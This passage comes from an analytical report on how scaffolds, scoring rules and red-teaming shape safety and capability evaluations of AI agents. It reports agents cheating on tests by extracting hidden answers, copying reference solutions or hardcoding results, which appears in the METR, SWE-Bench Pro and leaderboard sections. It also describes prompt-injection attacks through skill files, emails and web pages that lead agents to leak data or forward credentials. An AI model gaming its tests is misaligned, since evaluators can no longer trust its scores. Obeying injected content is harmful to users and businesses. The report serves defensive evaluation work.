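A scaffold's name is a poor guide to whether it loses information. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, has its own version of map-reduce, and in Gringras's set-up its workers also saw the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions with the same model, LangChain's version lost 4 points, while Gringras's own lost 28. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the gap is large.

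### Answer format and scoring

The lost answer options raised the question of how much the multiple-choice format itself affects a safety score. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions, each with and without answer options, and collected 4,400 answers.

| Test | With options | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
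| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences of roughly 5 to 20 points are much larger than the average effect of ReAct or the critic. They can also change which model looks safest. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often (57.1 per cent, against 42.1 for Opus), but Opus did best on the open-ended version (75.0 per cent, against 60.0 for GPT-5.2).

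Part of the 5 to 20 point improvement in open conversation may come from lenient marking rather than better behavior. Software scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones. Scores fell on MMLU, which makes uniform leniency less likely, but each test had its own marking instructions, so the judge could have been lenient on some and strict on others. Gringras had another language model check 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers, and it found no lenient marks. He considers a blinded re-marking by people the better check, but this has not yet been done.

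Scoring rules also distorted other results. On the refusal benchmark, an earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keyword. This method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings; one apparent 14.2-point decline for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point gain under the language-model judge. In a side experiment, the scoring code counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Fixing this bug reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

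Someone certifying the refund agent could be misled by comparing a supplier's multiple-choice score for the model with the shop's open-ended score for the agent. Any difference could come from the scaffold, the format or the marking. Only a comparison that keeps the questions and scoring the same can isolate the scaffold's effect.

### Why the variance figure looks so small

In Gringras's analysis, the type of scaffold accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes and the benchmark for 15.1 per cent. A rough calculation shows that scaffolds can still matter even when their share of the variance is this small.

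A scaffold can cause one extra failure in 14 questions and still explain almost none of the variance in safety, because most of the variance comes from differences between individual answers within each condition. Each answer counts as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. The four conditions average 73.65 per cent safe, so the variance of a single answer is about 0.7365 × 0.2635, or 0.194. The conditions' averages differ from 73.65 per cent by 2.25, 1.45, 1.35 and 5.05 percentage points. As proportions, the squares of these differences average about 0.00086, which is 0.4 per cent of 0.194 and close to the published share.

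Opposite effects also cancel out in this calculation. Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain on sycophancy leave the scaffold's average almost unchanged, though either change would matter a great deal to a company using that model. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst of the four conditions was 47.5 points. The shop will run one model in one scaffold, so it needs to know the effect for that pair.

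Gringras also asked whether one overall safety score would distinguish models consistently with different scaffolds and benchmarks. He used a *generalizability coefficient*, which is 0 when score differences reflect only the choice of tests and 1 when they reflect only stable differences between models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879.

With complete data from only five models, the interval is too wide to tell whether the overall score is useless or very good. That is a sound reason not to base a launch decision on this particular average of four benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the true reliability is low, and it isn't evidence against the separate benchmark scores. The largest source of inconsistency was that different models did well on different benchmarks, so the result is not chiefly about scaffolds. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises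 the reliability estimate to 0.58, though the interval still starts at zero.

### How far the experiment reaches

All four benchmarks measure safety only indirectly, through a model's written answers to set questions about bias, truth, opinions and refusals. None of the runs gave a model the means to harm anyone, and the benchmarks don't test for the refund agent's worst failures, such as paying a stranger. The scaffolds were also simple. ReAct had no access to outside information, and fewer than a quarter of its logged runs used a tool, so its near-zero average effect may not hold for agents that search the web or change records.

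Each scaffold also combined structure and prompts, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. A configuration error limited every output to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), half the length Gringras had planned for the scaffolds.

The study's most unusual weakness is its lack of independence from one of the models under test, Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras, the sole author, used to build most of the testing software. Many small choices, such as how to format a prompt or extract an answer, could have unintentionally favoured Opus. Gringras reports this prominently, and he used the same code for every model and published that code. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant, but the models still differ strongly in how they respond to scaffolds. The main findings are therefore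 hard to attribute to favouritism, especially as Opus had one of the largest losses. Gringras still asks for a replication by another team using software built with a different model.

### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) also found, in a much smaller experiment, that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. Their paper, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, begins with a logical argument. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to advise on drug interactions. One hospital uses the model's first answer, and the other makes the model ask about the patient's medicines and allergies before answering. No test of the model alone can reveal a difference between the two products. This follows from how the example is set up, but it doesn't show how large such differences are in practice.

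The researchers then audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user to check it, for example by stating its assumptions. To see whether a scaffold could make answers easier to check, they tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout with four system prompts. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three instructed the model, respectively, to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to verify the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, and two outside coders scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 without seeing the prompts.

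On the 12 questions with missing details, the verification prompt raised Opus's average score for checkable answers from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama 4 Scout scored highest with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and dropped to 0.50 with the verification prompt.

These "scaffolds" were only instructions, with no tools, memory or documents. Each average rests on 12 transcripts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The coders rescored everything after a call to settle disagreements about the scale, so their high final agreement partly reflects that discussion. Hiding the prompts can't have fully blinded them, because an answer that lists its confidence and assumptions reveals what the model was told to do. The experiment still suggests that if the shop's supplier replaces the model and keeps the instructions, the instructions may stop working.

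### Adding documents

Retrieval is the part of the refund agent that neither experiment covered. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched documents, makes models safer. It might, because the answers can rest on vetted documents. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to each of eleven models from 2023 and 2024, first directly and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

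Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. Harmful Wikipedia passages explain only a small part of this increase. About 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and even with those sets Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time. The proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe whole relied on constructed agents, whereas this experiment measured the effect in an existing model with retrieved Wikipedia passages.

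When An and colleagues read a sample of these answers, they found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. However, the retrieval runs also used different instructions from the direct ones, so the documents may not be the whole cause.

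Some of the results support testing the model alone. The order of the models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe, with 0.7 per cent unsafe answers when the documents were harmless. A buyer who used the direct test to choose between models would usually have chosen well, but would have badly misjudged the failure rate, on which a certificate depends. Gemma 7B's slight apparent improvement in safety with harmless documents could also mislead a buyer. In a separate retrieval test, the model refused 22 per cent of ordinary questions, apparently because it was poor at extracting answers from the text.

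*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), also known as *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, reports similar results. Retrieval made its agents more accurate on factual questions, but they refused less often, showed more bias and received lower safety scores. Larger models in Google's Gemma family were generally safer, but safety declined at every size tested, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

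Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times, so their percentages are a poor guide to current products. More recent work includes *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of models with retrieval. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) builds on recent findings that agents may carry out harmful requests that the same model would refuse in a chat, and tries to locate the part of the agent's input responsible. The difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones gives a "refusal direction", and researchers can measure how far a tool description or another part of the input moves the model along it. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which a shop that rents its model is unlikely to have. The shop can still remove one part of the input at a time and count how many harmful requests the agent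 refuses.

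## Experiments that change the scaffold and measure capability

Changing the scaffold can change a model's score by far more than the 7 points by which map-reduce lowered the average safety score in Gringras's study. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning benchmarks, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, both on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

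ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the model's use of actions with a human baseline, so a score of 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7 per cent of the games.

### One model, two scaffolds

The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and applies *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

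The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

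The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. The adapter also cost less at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. The effort setting matters less in the adapter, where scores range over only 3 points, compared with 45 in the Standard harness. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, so someone who saw only the Standard results might wrongly conclude that it needs long reasoning to play these games well.

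ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter score to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own context management. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how many reports misleadingly compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

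### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI had already argued that the official scaffold was lowering its models' scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's later results for Astra support its explanation.

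*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and scaffolds. If S(m, s) is the true success rate of model m in scaffold s, the model's capability on a task is the highest value of S(m, s) over every scaffold that anyone could build. A test in one scaffold measures only one of those values, so its result can't exceed the model's capability except by luck or faulty scoring. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt or a better memory.

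This limit is acceptable when the shop wants to know how many refunds its own agent gets right, because the shop will run only one configuration. Arguing that a model can't cause harm requires an upper bound on what it can do, and therefore some reason to think that better elicitation wouldn't change the result.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. They tested nearly every combination of model and benchmark, but used only one scaffold on more than half of the benchmarks.

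Specialised scaffolds usually beat general-purpose ones where the two could be compared. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers, the specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of software repairs, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons. The best choice could also depend on the model. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Anthropic's Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

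Two of the leaderboard's best-known findings should be interpreted with caution. To illustrate the effect of scaffolds, the paper compares two runs that differed ninefold in cost ($171 and $1,577) but only two points in accuracy. The cheaper run used GPT-5 in SeeAct and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, so part of the difference may come from the models. The abstract also says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 of 36 runs counted include some in which accuracy stayed the same.

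Kapoor and colleagues found faults in the logs that were not visible in the scores. They used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample by hand. In roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles won't have caused all of these failures, but the failures are weak evidence that the model lacked the ability to do the tasks.

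Other faults raised scores. In eight cases agents found the benchmark's answers online, and some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One customer-service scaffold that was supplied with the benchmark contained examples from the test. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to exclude those runs.

The logs also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give such an agent the same zero as one that declines to answer. If the shop scored its refund agent this way, paying a stranger would score the same as handing a difficult case to staff. Some providers also replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so a certificate that recorded only the name would not identify what was tested.

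### Separating the model's share from the scaffold's

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later version of the leaderboard with 29,923 runs and 13 scaffolds. It used the same kind of reliability coefficient as Gringras, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only stable differences. Across the nine benchmarks, the coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

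More tasks would hardly help. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / n],

where σ² is variance, n is the number of scaffolds, and the second term covers models doing unusually well or badly in particular scaffolds. If the two variances were equal, two scaffolds would limit reliability to 0.67 however many tasks the tester added, while eight scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.89. In the leaderboard's data, an infinite supply of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web it would raise reliability from 0.148 to only 0.153.

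These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The coefficient for systems is also higher partly by definition, because it counts the scaffold's contribution as part of what is being measured. That definition is right for the refund agent, but a certificate needs reliable scores, and Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings.

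Experiments that run every model in every scaffold can better separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five openly available models in five scaffolds on 107 medical and hospital-administration tasks, three times each. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold by itself accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in the medical study and 0.3 per cent in the programming study, so the results appear to conflict.

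Most of the conflict comes from how the two studies calculated the shares of variance. The programming study divided up the variance of individual passes and failures, which makes the scaffold's share look small, as it did in Gringras's experiment. The medical study averaged each run's results over tasks before dividing up the variance. Comparing only the shares for the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them is fairer, though still rough.

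| Source of variance | Wang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 58% | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 12% | 0.29% |
| Fit between model and scaffold | 12% | 0.36% |
| Task | Averaged out | 31.7% |
| Remaining variation | 18% | 65.0% |
| Scaffold and fit, as a share of the first three rows | 29% | 20% |

On this basis the two studies agree reasonably well. The model matters most, and the scaffold and its fit with the model together account for between a fifth and a third of the differences between systems.

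The scaffolds in the programming study also had little room to affect the scores of two models, which solved about 96 to 98 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold. The weakest model, Inkling, solved between 84.1 and 91.6 per cent, depending on the scaffold. Token use differed more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that token use differed fortyfold while pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. The scaffold can make a larger difference to a model's score on harder tasks. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That version of the benchmark contained many faulty tasks, which may have contributed to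 the gap.

Medical agents often lost points because they never delivered an answer. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that the same model answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time. Without summaries of older history, one model ran out of space in 67 of 72 browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44 per cent to about 5 per cent. Their models were fairly small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models, but the loss of memory resembles what happened on ARC-AGI-3.

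The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used a benchmark of questions for general assistants. In one analysis, a scaffold multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for the reference model and by about 0.4 for Claude Haiku. In a second analysis, the benefit to the reference model nearly disappeared.

The test closest to the refund agent is very small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 retail customer-service tasks in four scaffolds. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in one scaffold and six in another. But when the researchers repeated an unchanged configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. Chance could therefore explain much of the four-task gap, though it less convincingly explains why the ReAct scaffold came last with all three models.

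### The scoring rule

Capability scores also depend on what the tester counts as a success. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, met the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.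 METR (2026) calculated the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to judge the model's behavior, but it may understate ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from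 OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts can also influence how often a model cheats. The shop can choose its scoring rule more easily. If its agent marked a complaint as resolved without paying a refund that was due, the tester should record a failure, even if the agent might have acted differently under other instructions.

### A fixed scaffold or the best one

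*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, favours testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model without its tools doesn't represent the product. The paper acknowledges that, under this approach, a model would seem to become more intelligent whenever someone built a better scaffold for it, much as a person might with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical event no longer tests memory if the system can search the web.

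A fixed scaffold is useful for comparing models because it avoids crediting a model with its engineers' work, but it still favours some models over others. The web-browsing results would have favoured Anthropic's models or OpenAI's, depending on which scaffold the testers had fixed. OpenAI recommends the settings that companies use in their products. This is fairer to models trained to work with those settings, but it makes it harder to tell a better model from a better scaffold. Running every model in several scaffolds, as Hardy and colleagues recommend, deals with both problems but costs more. ARC Prize publishes both of its scores with clear labels.

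If the shop only wants to replace the model in its refund agent, it should test each candidate in the agent's existing scaffold. If it is also willing to rewrite the prompts and tool descriptions, it can give its engineers equal time to adapt the agent to each model, then compare the resulting systems on fresh complaints.

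## Red-teaming of complete agents

Red-teaming adds an attacker to the test. None of these capability tests included one, but the shop will face some. Someone may ask for a refund for a kettle they never bought, or for another customer's address, and may keep rewording the request for hours until the agent complies.

To red-team a chatbot, a tester mostly types messages and reads the replies. An agent can be attacked through many more inputs. Besides the customer's message, the refund agent's model reads any attached documents, the policy passages that the search program fetches, the notes on the order, the descriptions of its tools and whatever it has stored from earlier conversations. Anyone who can write to one of these other sources can attempt an indirect prompt injection, and the customer whose request started the run may not know about it.

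An agent can do damage through its actions as well as its words. The shop can apologise for a rude reply, but it may never recover €40 paid to a stranger. The final state of the shop's records therefore matters more than the agent's last message. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated workplaces. They found that with two of the four scaffolds, agents frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, which a grader who read only the last message would record as a refusal. This probably happens because these scaffolds send several tool calls at once, so the model can't weigh the consequences of each.

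Older benchmarks were narrower. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. AgentHarm uses 440 tasks, based on 110 harmful behaviours, to measure whether an agent will do something harmful when its user asks outright. Chen and colleagues object that its tools are static and artificial, so they can't reproduce what happens when an agent's actions change its surroundings. InjecAgent (2024) hid the harmful instruction in material the agent reads, and GPT-4 in a ReAct scaffold followed it 24 per cent of the time.

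### Skill files, emails and web pages

Wei and colleagues tested personal assistants that can read a user's files and email, browse the web and run programs. Their main scaffold was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. They wrote 120 cases in software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and computer infrastructure. Each case hides hostile content in a *skill file* (standing instructions for a type of task), in an email from an apparently trustworthy sender, or on a web page.

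The user in these tests is innocent. The conversation runs to 64 turns, and the agent does more than 40 turns of ordinary office work before it reaches the hostile content. Later requests for reports and emails give it chances to pass on what it shouldn't. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three times, for 2,520 runs in all, and took the majority result.

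| Model and scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
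| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Average of the seven rows | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% | 56.1% |

The averages count Sonnet three times. Counting each model once, on OpenClaw, gives 75.5 per cent for skill files, 60.5 for emails and 43.0 for web pages, which leaves the order unchanged. The shop's policy documents are its closest equivalent to a skill file, because the agent has to treat them as authoritative. A red team should therefore check who can edit them, which no test of the model alone would cover.

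The overall rates also combine very different harms. Sonnet leaked data in 65 per cent of the cases that aimed at a leak, but it never forwarded login credentials or destroyed anything. GPT-5.1 did each in 60 to 63 per cent of the relevant cases. Wei and colleagues call Sonnet's zeros a hard boundary, which may be too strong. If the five types of harm had equal shares of the 120 cases, each zero would rest on 24 cases and be compatible with a true rate of almost 12 per cent.

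Moving Sonnet from OpenClaw to Nanobot, a lighter scaffold, raised the overall rate by 8.6 points and made email the most dangerous entry point. NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw, adds limits on network and file access, but these didn't lower the rate here. The evidence for a scaffold effect is weaker than the paper suggests. If the results on the two scaffolds were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.6-point gap would run from about −4 to +21 points. Using the same cases on both should narrow it somewhat. Each entry point also has 40 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 40 gives 33.3 or 20.8 per cent. The researchers may have used fewer cases for the extra scaffolds or counted them differently, in which case the rates aren't directly comparable. These problems are much less likely to account for the 35-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw.

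Two smaller experiments suggest that results depend on how closely a test resembles real use. On eight financial cases, cutting the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered the success rate from 77.5 to 50.0 per cent for Sonnet and from 95.0 to 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.1. On eight infrastructure cases, Sonnet leaked all 40 planted secrets when the files named the user's colleagues, but only 19 when they gave job titles instead. A company that tested its agent in short conversations on anonymised records could easily get better results than its customers would.

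### The same attacks on eight agents

Chen and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their platform imitates more than 50 services in 14 fields, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. It took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours. Each of its 3,876 attack tasks has its own program that checks the simulated service afterwards, for instance to see whether an unauthorised payment went through.

Another 2,806 tasks contain no attack and measure whether the agent can do ordinary work. Without them, a tester might mistake a weak agent for a safe one, because an agent that can't finish its own tasks often can't finish the attacker's either.

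An AI agent developed the attacks against a stand-in such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, with up to ten rounds to improve each one. The researchers selected from the attacks that worked and ran the same set on each of eight configurations. An attack is direct if the user is the attacker and indirect if a third party plants the hostile content.

| Scaffold | Model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
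|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, although indirect attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. In customer service, the field closest to the refund agent's work, indirect attacks succeeded 75.1 per cent of the time against Google's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro and 23.4 per cent of the time against Claude Code.

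The researchers also asked the agents directly for the harmful results, without any attack technique, and almost all of them refused. A test limited to direct requests would have found almost nothing wrong, yet between 18 and 56 per cent of the indirect attacks on the same agents succeeded. This is a better argument against relying on refusal scores than any difference between scaffolds, because the agent and its goals stay the same and only the attacker's effort changes.

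GPT-5.2 was tested in two scaffolds, which allows a comparison like the one in ClawSafety but with far more cases. The success rate of indirect attacks was 11.1 percentage points lower in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's scaffold. With about 2,000 indirect tasks, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It varied widely by type of work. In office workflows, the rate was 63.1 per cent in OpenAI's scaffold and 26.1 per cent in OpenClaw, while in legal work the rates were 66.2 and 65.0 per cent. However, the automated attacker had practised on an agent in OpenAI's scaffold, so some of the attacks may have suited that scaffold better.

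Chen and colleagues attribute the lower attack success against Claude Code and OpenClaw to protective instructions in their prompts. They found that elaborate attacks still succeeded, so they recommend controls outside the prompt, such as external guardrails and limits on what the agent can execute. Their main comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because whole scaffolds differ in many other ways. Their recommendation is consistent with the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which a contract checker kept working with a weaker model but prompt instructions did not. Guardrails also have to check sequences of actions, because tool calls that seem harmless one at a time can combine to cause harm, as Li, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *STAC*.

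### Attackers who adapt and try again

Running identical attacks on every agent allows a fair comparison, but a real attacker can tailor attacks to a particular agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much this matters in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces.

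The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. The agent was the same throughout, so a certificate quoting the 11 per cent figure would have understated how vulnerable it was.

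Attackers can also try the same attack repeatedly. CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, with an average success rate of 57 per cent. When it tried each attack 25 times, an average of 80 per cent succeeded at least once.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At an attack success rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6 per cent, even though the 2 per cent rate may look like a pass.

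For CAISI's average success rate of 57 per cent, the formula predicts near-certain success within 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 80 per cent. The five tasks differed a lot in difficulty, and repetition adds little to an attack that the agent nearly always resists. So when an average rate covers both easy and hard attacks, the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating one of them. But it understates the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure and changes approach, as financially motivated attackers usually do.

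Public competitions get closer to this kind of attacker. In March 2026, the red-teaming company Gray Swan announced the results of a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026). Some attempts succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

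Over 50 independent attempts, these rates would give about a 22 and a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Contestants share ideas and vary in skill, so both figures are only rough guides, but the difference between the models still matters. The shop can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by passing an account to staff after three suspicious requests. This protection comes entirely from the system, and a per-attempt rate doesn't reflect it.

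If the shop's red team makes 300 attempts on the refund agent and none succeeds, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with 50 attempts would still have an almost 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the shop needs a rate of about 0.1 per cent or less, and demonstrating such a rate would take roughly 2,900 attempts without a success.

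Like the limit for ordinary refund requests, this limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Attackers look for inputs the testers missed. CAISI could have repeated the old attack ten thousand times and measured its 11 per cent success rate to a decimal place without learning anything about the attack that succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

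Red-teamers can also look for harm that an agent causes when no attacker is involved. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test followed cases in which agents under evaluation had acted against real people and organisations, including during one of AISI's exercises.

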